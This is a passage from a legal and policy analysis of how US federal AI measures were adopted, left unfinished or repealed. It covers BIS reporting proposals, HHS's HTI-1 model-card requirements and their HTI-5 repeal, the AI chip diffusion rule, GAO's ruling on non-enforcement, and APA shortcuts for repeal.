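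The revocation did not change the DPA or Executive Order 13603, the older order through which a president had delegated the survey power to Commerce. Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, but as long as the relevant part remained in force, another administration could send out a similar survey within weeks.

### The proposal on cloud customers

A foreign developer can train a large model on rented American computers without importing chips. Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce chose another test, a model met this description if it needed more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster as large as the one described above. The companies would also have to ensure that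 their foreign resellers checked customers' identities, and stop supplying any reseller that did not report such training runs.

The Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 statute that Trump later used for his tariffs, rather than the Defense Production Act. In a notice to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, Biden connected the new obligations to a continuing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

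The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against the tariffs would probably not invalidate a rule of this kind, because the statute expressly lets the President require records and reports about the foreign transactions it covers. A challenger would have a better chance against a particular provision, such as the duty to cut off resellers, than against the reporting requirement.

The proposal also had some support from the other party. The idea of checking cloud customers' identities came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, and left in place when he revoked Biden's order. Even so, Commerce has not issued a final rule. The change of president cannot fully explain this, because Biden's officials had almost a year to finish the rule after publishing the proposal.

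### The proposal on reports by AI developers

In September 2024, BIS proposed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), which would have replaced its one-time survey with quarterly reports. Companies above the thresholds would notify BIS of their large training runs and clusters, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had reported "no changes" seven times. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the model threshold as 10^26, the same as in the executive order. Clusters needed connections of at least 300 gigabits per second, so the proposal would have covered fewer of them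 than the order did.

The public had 30 days to comment, and some commenters wanted a stronger rule. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, asked for fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the research group IAPS, also suggested letting employees and outsiders report voluntarily. After comments closed, BIS had only about 14 weeks before the inauguration to answer them and issue a final rule.

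BIS did not finish the rule before Trump revoked the order, but the revocation did not end the proposal. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) listed it among the items on the agency's regulatory agenda. That is weak evidence that anyone intended to complete it, because an agenda entry does not commit an agency to act. BIS has not made the rule final, so developers have no legal duty to follow it.

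### Would the reporting rule survive in court?

If BIS issued the rule today and a developer sued, the developer would probably start with the text of the DPA, which authorizes the President to gather information to administer the act, including through "industry studies" of whether American industry can support the national defense. The developer would say that a study normally ends once it has answered its question, while these reports would continue for as long as the company trained large models. Whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a pathogen also seems to have little to do with whether American industry can supply the military.

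BIS has a good answer to the first point. The DPA lets the President "require such reports" as may be necessary or appropriate, and studies are only one of the purposes it names. On the second point, BIS argued in its proposal that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to know which companies can supply advanced models, whether those models are reliable and whether an enemy could disable them. As for weapons, BIS wanted to know whether to invest in protecting the country against adversaries who misuse the models. The DPA's definition of national defense supports that aim because it includes homeland security. But the connection between a red-team test and industrial capacity is indirect, and since *Loper Bright* a judge need not accept BIS's reading of the statute merely because it is reasonable.

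The wording of the delegation also favors BIS. Congress let the President decide what information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion." Under *Loper Bright*, the word "appropriate" alone gives an agency room to choose, and the full phrase gives it more. A court would check that BIS stayed within the act's purposes, but it should let the agency choose between quarterly and yearly reports. Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not remove this authority, because BIS received it through Executive Order 13603.

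The major questions doctrine is a smaller threat to the proposed BIS reporting rule than to a license requirement. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that, under the doctrine and other principles of administrative law, an agency would need new legislation before it could require companies to get approval to release a model. The BIS rule would only require reports. It would apply to companies with very large computing budgets and fit into existing BIS regulations on industrial surveys. The developer could describe reporting as the first step toward licensing, since BIS said it wanted the information partly to decide whether further action was necessary. A judge might be suspicious, but governments commonly collect information before deciding whether to regulate.

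The worst problem is the administrative record. To show that defense products use AI, BIS relied heavily on company web pages, including those of NVIDIA, IBM and Raytheon's parent company. That may be enough for a fact that nobody seriously disputes. The thresholds are harder to defend. BIS took them largely from Executive Order 14110, and it told the public that the order dictated much of what companies would have to report. Once the order was revoked, BIS could no longer cite it as a reason. Even a presidential instruction still in force may not be reason enough, since the agencies that paused wind energy permits in 2025 relied on one and lost in court.

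To win in court, BIS would have to give its own reasons why 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold, why it needs each category of information, and why comments from October 2024 are still adequate for a technology that has changed so much. Publishing a new proposal would be safer. If BIS issued the old proposal unchanged, it would probably lose because its explanation was inadequate, even if the court accepted its authority.

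### HTI-1, a rule that the health department finished

The Department of Health and Human Services took a slower route. Its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification program for electronic health record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, so companies that sell to them have a strong reason to seek certification. According to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*, 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software to support care.

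In April 2023, ONC proposed new conditions for certified software that includes predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), known as HTI-1, on January 9, 2024. The rule required developers to let users see information about how such a tool was designed, trained and evaluated, including whether anyone had tested it for fairness. Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied and publish a summary of how they did so. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 items of information, including who paid for a tool, which patients it was meant for and how well it performed. People in the industry called the result a "model card."

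ONC described these requirements as "especially aligned" with Executive Order 14110, but it had proposed them six months before Biden signed the order. Its authority came from the HITECH Act of 2009 and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, so Trump's revocation of the order had no legal effect on HTI-1. JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* reports that developers had to comply from December 31, 2024, which was less than three weeks before Trump's inauguration. They still had to comply afterwards.

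### HTI-5, the repeal

The new administration proposed removing the model cards on December 22, 2025, 11 months after taking office. The proposal, HTI-5, would have eliminated 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven more, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ONC's reasons for removing the AI requirements were a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

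ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, eliminating 14 criteria instead of 34. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) calls this a significant scaling back. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations and dropped or postponed proposals it had criticized.

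*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reviews each provision and finds that ONC completely removed both the model card disclosure duty and the risk management duty. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the disclosure duty opposed its removal, but ONC did not have to follow the majority.

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety fell under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. Some commenters replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not for doctors treating patients. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

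If a hospital sued, its best argument would resemble the one that won *State Farm*, where an agency dropped a car safety rule without considering an obvious alternative. Here, if doctors do not read the cards at the bedside, the alternative would be for developers to give them to hospitals before purchase and leave them off the doctor's screen. ONC would need to show that it had considered something like this. The hospital could plausibly claim an injury because it would have to negotiate or pay for information that developers previously had to provide.

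ONC would still have a reasonable chance of winning. Under *Fox*, it does not have to prove its new policy is better than the old one, and it has at least a year of experience with the cards that it lacked in 2024. The statutes also give it considerable freedom to decide what voluntary certification should include. A court would probably uphold the repeal if ONC answers the point about hospital buyers in more than a sentence or two.

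The repeal is final but has not yet taken effect. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a November 2026 report to Congress, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, with a few provisions following on January 1. Congress could cancel the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, but Trump could veto the resolution. The department expects the whole HTI-5 rule to save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever.

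### What the legal form changed

| Measure | Form | Authority | Time to make | Time to undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Executive order, carried out by survey | Defense Production Act | 88 days from order to survey | One day | The power to send surveys, if Congress keeps it in force |
| Cloud customer rule | Proposed rule | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Three months from order to proposal, never finished | Nothing to undo | A proposal with no legal force |
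| BIS rule on reports by developers | Proposed rule | Defense Production Act | Ten months from order to proposal, never finished | Nothing to undo | A proposal with no legal force, on the agency's agenda in September 2025 |
| HTI-1 requirements for AI tools | Rule after notice and comment | HITECH Act and 21st Century Cures Act | Nine months from proposal to final rule | Ten months from proposal to final repeal, 12 until it takes effect | The AI duties until December 28, 2026, then a narrower standard for decision support |

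Part of this pattern follows from the law, which makes an executive order much easier to cancel than a final rule. But HTI-1 was less protected than the table suggests. The repeal takes effect about 23 months after the inauguration, and the government waited 11 months to propose it, so the repeal process accounts for only the remaining 12. The administration may have cared less about health software than about Biden's main order on AI, which it revoked on its first day.

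The measures also differed in substance. The executive order covered the most powerful models of any kind and drew national political attention, while HTI-1 added disclosures to an established program. Trump might have overlooked the health requirements for months even if Biden had put them in an executive order, and his officials might have immediately started repealing Commerce's reporting rule if the department had finished it in 2024. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a measure's substance from that of its legal form. None of the four was an interim final rule, the form Commerce used in January 2025 for the diffusion rule, which limited exports of AI chips.

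When the health department proposed HTI-5, it also announced that it was withdrawing certain unfinalized parts of an earlier proposal, HTI-2 (HHS 2025). It could drop those parts with an announcement, but it needed ten months to complete the repeal of HTI-1's AI requirements. This comparison is better evidence that finalizing a rule matters than the contrast between HTI-1 and Executive Order 14110, because the same office acted under the same president in both cases, although the content still differed.

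Whether the extra year was worthwhile depends on whether the rule was useful. If ONC is right that hardly anyone used the model cards, the process made developers maintain them for a year after the government had decided they were useless. If the critics are right, hospitals got nearly two years of information about tools they were using on patients. Hospitals also now have a list of 31 items to request, which Nonalgorithmic advises them to write into their purchase contracts.

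## The chip diffusion rule, from publication to formal repeal

Five days before President Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule. It limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world and required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment on it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 19, 2026, so exporters remained legally subject to it for 18 months after the announcement.

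### Chips for three groups of countries

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before the *Federal Register* published it. BIS gave companies until May 15, 120 days after publication, to comply, and gave data centers a year to meet certain security requirements.

Sending the most powerful AI chips to any foreign country now required a license, unless an exception applied. The exceptions and license review policies divided the world into three groups. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, lists 18 allied destinations in the most favored group, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

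| Destination | The most powerful chips | Weights of controlled models |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 allied destinations | No license for American and allied companies that certified how they would use the chips | No license for American and allied companies with secure storage |
| Most other countries | BIS would normally grant a license until the country reached its quota, and deny it afterwards | The same exception for American and allied companies, but BIS would normally refuse others |
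| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | BIS would normally refuse a license | No exception, and BIS would normally refuse local companies |

The restrictions depended on where the buyer was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, for example, could not use the exception for allies.

BIS set the quotas in units of total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common data center chip, has a TPP of about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A country's quota could double if its government gave the United States certain assurances. Small buyers outside the embargoed countries could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

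Large data center operators could apply for a standing authorization instead of separate licenses. American and allied companies that held the broadest kind could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied group, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company from the middle group could get a separate allowance for each country where it operated, and each allowance would have grown from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

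### The control on model weights

BIS created a new export category, 4E091, for model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training them took more than 10^26 operations. Biden's executive order had used the same figure for its reporting requirement.

The effective threshold could rise as open models improved. If someone published a model so capable that matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less computing power would no longer need a license, since a foreign buyer could already download something about as good.

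Suppose an American developer wanted to run a closed model above the threshold in Brazil. To give the weights to a Brazilian company, it needed a license that BIS would normally refuse. It could send them without a license to an American or allied company's data center in Brazil if the data center met the rule's security standards. For example, if someone could copy out the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, reviewed set of functions. The developer could also keep the weights in the United States and serve Brazilian customers over the internet.

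A developer could publish its model weights worldwide, including in China, because the rule exempted intentional publication. This exemption was consistent with the export regulations, which generally do not control published information. The license requirement therefore applied only to weights that a developer wanted to keep secret.

The requirement also covered weights produced in data centers abroad that used chips the United States controlled, so foreign developers could not avoid it by training there. If a customer from outside the United States and the allied group wanted to rent computing power to train a controlled model, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

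### A press release instead of a repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce issued a press release headed "Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule." In it, the department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive," told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The comment period on the original rule was still open. The docket eventually listed 67 comments, according to the Federal Register (2025).

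The web version of the press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said Commerce had "initiated" one. The difference later mattered in a legal decision by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) reports Commerce's explanation that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process was finished.

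Commerce announced a rescission of the control on model weights in May 2025 and declined to enforce it from then on, but did not repeal it until November 2026. The common claim that the Trump administration "rescinded" the control in May 2025 is inaccurate. The license requirement was still in section 742.6(a)(13) of title 15 when GAO's lawyers checked the regulations as they stood on April 17, 2026. BIS had amended the same part of the code that January through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and had left the requirement in place.

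The common statement is close enough for someone who only wants to know whether the government was stopping exports of model weights. A company's lawyers could not rely on it, because until November 2026 sending controlled weights abroad without a license still violated a regulation unless an exception applied.

### Advice to exporters

After GAO's decision in May 2026, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule. The government has five years to bring a case for a violation, so it could pursue a June 2025 shipment until June 2030, during the next presidential term. The exporter could argue that it relied on the responsible agency's public promise, and a court might well find that persuasive. But a company about to ship several hundred million dollars' worth of chips may not want to depend on winning that argument.

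Pillsbury also warned about General Prohibition 10, a part of the export regulations that bars people from dealing in an item they know was exported illegally. It can apply to buyers, lenders and repair companies as well as the original exporter. If the first shipment lacked a license required by the diffusion rule, later transactions involving the same chips could also be unlawful.

The promise not to enforce the diffusion rule created another problem because the rule had replaced older controls. Before 2025, BIS had required licenses to export the best chips to particular groups of countries. The diffusion rule put those chips under its worldwide license requirement and kept narrower requirements mainly for less powerful ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear which provision still required a license to sell the best chips to, for example, a Chinese company's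 subsidiary in Malaysia.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that such sales needed a license wherever the subsidiary was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says Trump officials disagreed over whether there had ever been a gap. The confusion is understandable, because the diffusion rule's worldwide requirement plainly covered these sales, but BIS had told its staff not to enforce it. If BIS had repealed the rule properly in May 2025, it could have restored the older controls in the same document.

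### GAO finds that the directive was itself a rule

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announced rescission was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). GAO obtained Commerce's views in January 2026 and issued its decision on May 12.

GAO treated the press release as two actions. The planned rescission was not yet open to review, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. But the instruction not to enforce the rule was complete. It came from an agency, applied to every exporter, governed future conduct and carried out a policy, so it met the APA's definition of a rule, which the CRA uses.

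Commerce objected that the instruction was not a final agency action under the test federal courts use. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party may sue, while the CRA concerns Congress's oversight of agencies. GAO added that the instruction was definitive anyway, since Commerce had not asked for comments on it or described it as a draft.

Commerce also argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The CRA exempts rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect outsiders' rights or obligations, and GAO had applied that exemption to some enforcement policies. In 2018 GAO applied it to a Justice Department memo on prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, because the memo did not change what the immigration laws prohibited. In 2024 GAO applied it to a 12-month period in which the Education Department spared student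 borrowers the usual consequences of missing payments.

The student loan decision is the hardest of these to distinguish. Borrowers still owed their payments during the 12 months, just as exporters still had to comply with the diffusion rule. GAO relied on the borrowers' relief being temporary, with interest still accruing and penalties due to return. Commerce had set no end date and was acting as though the diffusion rule no longer existed. GAO also quoted Commerce's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties," which made it hard to call the instruction an internal matter.

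GAO's distinction makes sense, but it leaves agencies an easy way around the CRA. An agency can quietly bring no cases and get much of the same result without announcing a policy for GAO to review, though companies get less reassurance that way. Commerce's announcement was useful to exporters because it was public and covered everyone, and those features also made it a rule.

### What the decision could and could not do

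GAO cannot cancel an agency's action or order the agency to enforce a regulation. But The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that when GAO decides an unsubmitted action is a rule, both chambers of Congress by custom treat the date of the opinion as the date of submission. GAO's opinion therefore allowed Congress to consider canceling the non-enforcement policy a year after Commerce announced it. Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18.

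Trump could still have vetoed a resolution, and even if one had passed, BIS officials could have declined to bring individual cases. Because the CRA bars most lawsuits over its use, a company that wanted the diffusion rule enforced could not sue on the basis of GAO's opinion alone.

GAO's decision made the exporters' position harder to ignore. Under the CRA, a rule cannot take effect until the agency submits it to Congress, and Pillsbury noted that BIS had not submitted the press release. On GAO's reasoning, the promise not to enforce the diffusion rule had therefore never legally taken effect. Pillsbury concluded that the rule remained in force "without a legally valid action to exempt compliance."

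BIS formally repealed the rule six months later. The decision may have encouraged the repeal, but BIS had promised one from the beginning. The law firm Morrison Foerster points to other pressures in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026): global attention to the smuggling of advanced chips to China, and predictions that Congress would closely examine the administration's response.

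### The repeal came with new controls

The formal repeal is part of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), another interim final rule. It took effect on the day of publication, November 19, 2026, and the public may comment until January 19, 2027. BIS notes in its summary that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced." The new rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence," following an executive order.

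The rule replaces the worldwide license requirement with narrower controls. It restores the earlier license requirements for groups of countries that include China. It also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. American companies can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if the exporter reports the shipments.

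The rule also restricts a workaround that the diffusion rule had only partly addressed, in which a Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips rents them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014. The new rule largely avoids contradicting that opinion by regulating the chips instead of the cloud service. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

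A data center that starts serving such customers later can also need a license, even if it received its chips lawfully. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days to obtain one or "face future export restrictions." The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see in online shops and on social media.

Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule removes most of the diffusion rule, including category 4E091 and several license exceptions. Although the administration had called the diffusion rule ill-conceived, BIS kept an exception that lets private companies receive chips for development, production and storage before the chips go to customers. It also kept the diffusion rule's worldwide reach over certain chips made abroad with American technology.

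A repeal normally changes the law only from its effective date, so removing the rule from the code does not by itself make earlier unlicensed shipments lawful. Prosecution seems unlikely and inconsistent with the government's promise, but the five-year period for bringing cases continues to run.

### Why the APA did not stand in the way

BIS could issue both of these rules without prior comment because it acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Section 1762 of ECRA exempts these export controls from the APA's rulemaking requirements, including notice, comment and the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. It also exempts them from the APA's provisions on judicial review. Most other agencies would have needed good cause or another exception to skip prior comment.

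BIS cites this exemption routinely. A September 2025 rule in the Federal Register (2025) lists the three procedural requirements from which BIS was exempt. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published ten days before the agency repealed the diffusion rule, cites section 1762 again. The exemption does not cover the CRA, which is a separate chapter of the U.S. Code, so Warren could turn to GAO.

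The first consequence is that BIS could issue the rule quickly. BIS had run out of time to finish its 2024 proposal on reports by AI developers under the Defense Production Act. The diffusion rule was far more complicated and affected the chip trade worldwide, but BIS finished it in the administration's last full week. BIS invited comments afterwards, but the APA did not require it to answer them.

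BIS has a good reason for this speed. If it had proposed the new license requirement for Malaysia and Singapore and then taken comments for several months, buyers could have stocked up on chips before it took effect. But industry has no chance to point out mistakes until the rule is binding. Morrison Foerster writes that some of the November 2026 changes were unexpected and will have major implications for many industries. Comments may still lead BIS to correct the changes, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

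The exemption also made the diffusion rule easy to drop. BIS could delete the license requirement for model weights in a rule that took effect immediately, which the health department could not do when it repealed its AI transparency requirements. The exemption also removes the usual basis on which a court might have asked, under *State Farm*, why BIS did not keep that requirement and repeal only the chip quotas, which had caused much of the opposition abroad.

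BIS could have ended the legal uncertainty in May 2025 by publishing a short suspension of the rule. It later did this with another export rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. BIS issued that rule in September 2025, suspended it for a year in November 2025, and extended the suspension in November 2026, each time by publishing a rule in the *Federal Register*. Exporters could rely on those suspensions because they changed the regulation itself, whereas the press release on the diffusion rule only described what officials planned to do.

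The third consequence is that a lawsuit is much harder to win. A chip company could not have asked a court to strike down the diffusion rule's quotas as arbitrary under the APA, and a security group could not have used the APA to attack the repeal. A challenger can still argue that an export control violates the Constitution or that BIS acted entirely outside its powers, but courts accept the second argument only in extreme cases. Persuading a judge that the challenger's reading of ECRA was somewhat better than the agency's would not be enough, though it could be in an ordinary case after *Loper Bright*. A single company that receives an order under ECRA faces the same obstacle, which became important when Commerce used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

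In its press release, BIS (2026) described the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. That statement could have caused trouble in an ordinary APA case. Agencies had lost the wind energy case after relying on a similar instruction from the President. A company that objects to the 12 million TPP threshold could cite the statement as a sign that BIS had not chosen the figure itself. The company can raise that objection in a comment before January 19, but because of ECRA it will probably have no way to make a court consider it.

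## Repealing rules without public comment, and the dispute over remedies

BIS could repeal the diffusion rule immediately because Congress had exempted its export controls from the APA's procedures. Most agencies have no such exemption, and repealing a final rule often takes them a year or more. Since February 2025 the Trump administration has tried several ways to avoid that delay. It has also asked the Supreme Court to limit what judges can do when they find a rule unlawful. Most of the examples concern matters other than AI, such as air pollution, shower heads and medical bills. The rulings on procedure and remedies still matter for AI because most agencies would have to make or repeal an AI rule under the same APA provisions.

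### Repeal on the ground that a rule is unlawful

On February 19, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14219, which started a search for unlawful regulations. His April 9 memorandum, "Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations," directed agencies to check their rules against ten recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia v. EPA*, and then use the good cause exception to repeal the unlawful ones without notice and comment. The White House office that reviews regulations sent further instructions in May and October.

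Most AI rules would be easy to target with this method. They rest on old statutes, so an official who wants to repeal a rule can usually argue that *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine has undermined it.

The administration argues that comment is "unnecessary," one of the three grounds for good cause, when a rule is plainly unlawful. On this view, an agency cannot keep a rule that Congress never authorized, however many commenters like it, and a year of process means companies spend another year obeying a rule with no legal basis. Agencies already skip comment when Congress has canceled a rule or a court has struck it down in full, because they only need to update the Code of Federal Regulations. The administration wants to treat a rule in much the same way when the agency itself concludes that a Supreme Court decision makes it unlawful.

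Hart-Curran and Kranz reply that when Congress or a court has canceled a rule, someone other than the agency has already settled the matter. When an agency acts on its own reading of the law, they say, comments and courts are needed to test whether the rule is unlawful. They add that *Loper Bright* is about how judges read statutes and does not direct agencies to discard old rules. Even when an agency is right that its rule went too far, it can usually repeal only part of the rule, amend it, or give people time to adjust.

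Suppose the new head of the fictional Office of Model Testing decides that "reasonable safety standards" cannot include tests before release, and repeals the testing rule the same day. A commenter could have proposed requiring the same tests within 30 days after release. The Office would then have had to explain why it rejected that option, so comment was not unnecessary.

Courts have mostly favored the reply, though in somewhat different cases. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit said that an agency needs notice and comment even to repeal a rule that it made defectively. In 2025 a federal court in Texas rejected the government's claim that it could adopt a new reading of a statute without taking comments. But in early 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected a complaint that an agency had poorly explained a change of position, because the judges agreed with the agency's new reading of the law and thought it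 left the agency no choice. If courts extend that reasoning to the comment process, an agency that reads its statute correctly could skip comments without penalty. The Office would have trouble using this defense, because a word like "reasonable" nearly always leaves an agency some choice.

Few agencies have tried the theory so far. Hart-Curran and Kranz found none that had skipped comment based on a new statutory reading backed by *Loper Bright*. One likely reason is that skipping comment gives challengers another ground to sue. Even the health department, which announced in March 2025 that it would use the APA's exceptions more freely, took comments before repealing the AI requirements in HTI-1.

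Agencies have used other exceptions much more. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group cited by Hart-Curran and Kranz, found that about 31% of final rules between January 20 and July 31, 2025 were issued without notice and comment. Agencies skip comment for many routine rules under every president, so this figure alone does not show how much changed.

### Delays, direct final rules and orders from the President

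An agency can get some of the benefit of a repeal by postponing companies' compliance deadlines. In July 2025 EPA issued interim final rules that delayed pollution requirements for oil and gas producers, steelmakers and coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for making steel. It later took comments and issued final versions of the delays for oil, gas and steel. The D.C. Circuit then dismissed the challenges to the interim versions, so it never decided whether EPA had good cause.

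Postponing a rule works best between its publication and its compliance date. If a testing rule gave developers two years to prepare, officials would have two years in which to postpone it. Developers were already complying with HTI-1's AI requirements when Trump took office, so his officials could not simply postpone the start.

EPA first delayed the coke oven deadlines, calling them infeasible, then withdrew the delay in October 2025 after deciding that companies did not face significant immediate problems. A month later Trump exempted every coke oven from the standards for two years. He used a provision of the Clean Air Act that allows exemptions when the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires it. No president had used the provision before 2025. Environmental groups have sued, and the administration argues that courts essentially cannot review his decision.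 If Congress put a similar waiver in an AI statute, a president could suspend safety requirements without involving the agency that wrote them.

A less drastic shortcut is the direct final rule, in which the agency publishes a finished text with a future effective date and invites comments. If nobody objects, the rule takes effect. If an adverse comment arrives, the agency withdraws the rule and starts the ordinary process. This saves time on uncontroversial corrections, but it would save very little on the repeal of a contested AI rule, because at least one safety group or hospital would object.

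Some agencies have given a presidential order as their only reason for repealing a rule. In April 2025 the Energy Department repealed a definition that limited the flow of water from shower heads, one week after Trump told it to. Nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all shower heads already met the limit. A pending case over commercial fishing in an Atlantic marine monument raises the same issue with more at stake. The government lost the wind energy case with the same justification, so an agency that repealed an AI rule solely because of an executive order would be taking a considerable risk.

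The fastest method is to announce that the agency will not enforce a rule, as Commerce did with the diffusion rule.

### The soot standard that EPA stopped defending

EPA also tried to have a court vacate one of the agency's own rules. In March 2024 it had lowered the annual limit on fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air. Industry groups and a coalition of states sued, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case in December 2024, while Biden's EPA was still defending the rule. After the change of president, EPA asked the court to wait while the agency prepared a replacement. In November 2025 it instead sided with the challengers and asked the court to vacate the rule, which would have spared EPA the entire repeal process.

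On June 26, 2026, the court refused and unanimously upheld the rule. Vargas (2026) explains the statutory dispute in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*. The Clean Air Act requires a "thorough review" of the science and the standards every five years, and also lets EPA revise a standard "earlier or more frequently." The 2024 revision was an early one, based on a 2019 scientific assessment and a 2022 supplement covering newer studies. EPA now argued that early revisions also need a thorough review, and conceded that the supplement was not one.

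The judges rejected that reading, which would have invalidated the rule. They held that the requirement applies only to the five-year reviews, because a full review every time would stop EPA from responding promptly to new science. EPA also argued that it should have considered costs in 2024. Under earlier decisions, including one by the Supreme Court in 2001, the Clean Air Act does not let EPA consider costs when it sets these standards, so EPA could not rely on the most familiar argument for deregulation.

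The record from 2024 mattered as much as the statute. Trump's first administration had kept the limit at 12 in 2020, but the court found that EPA had adequately explained why it later reached a different conclusion and had enough scientific evidence for a limit of 9. After EPA's lawyers changed sides in 2025, the court still had the studies and explanations that the agency had published with the rule. A group of states led by California had also intervened to defend the rule, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Major Victory for Clean Air Nationwide* (2026). Health and environmental groups had joined the case too.

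An AI rule would rest on a different statute, and few statutes forbid an agency to consider costs. But a court asked to vacate an AI rule would be just as free to disagree with the agency's new leaders. The D.C. Circuit has also refused to vacate parts of a drinking water rule before considering the case in full. In March 2026 it refused to split off and pause that part of the case, according to Law360's *D.C. Circuit Denies EPA's Bid To Sever Parts Of PFAS Rule* (2026). The Eighth Circuit rejected a similar request from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2025.

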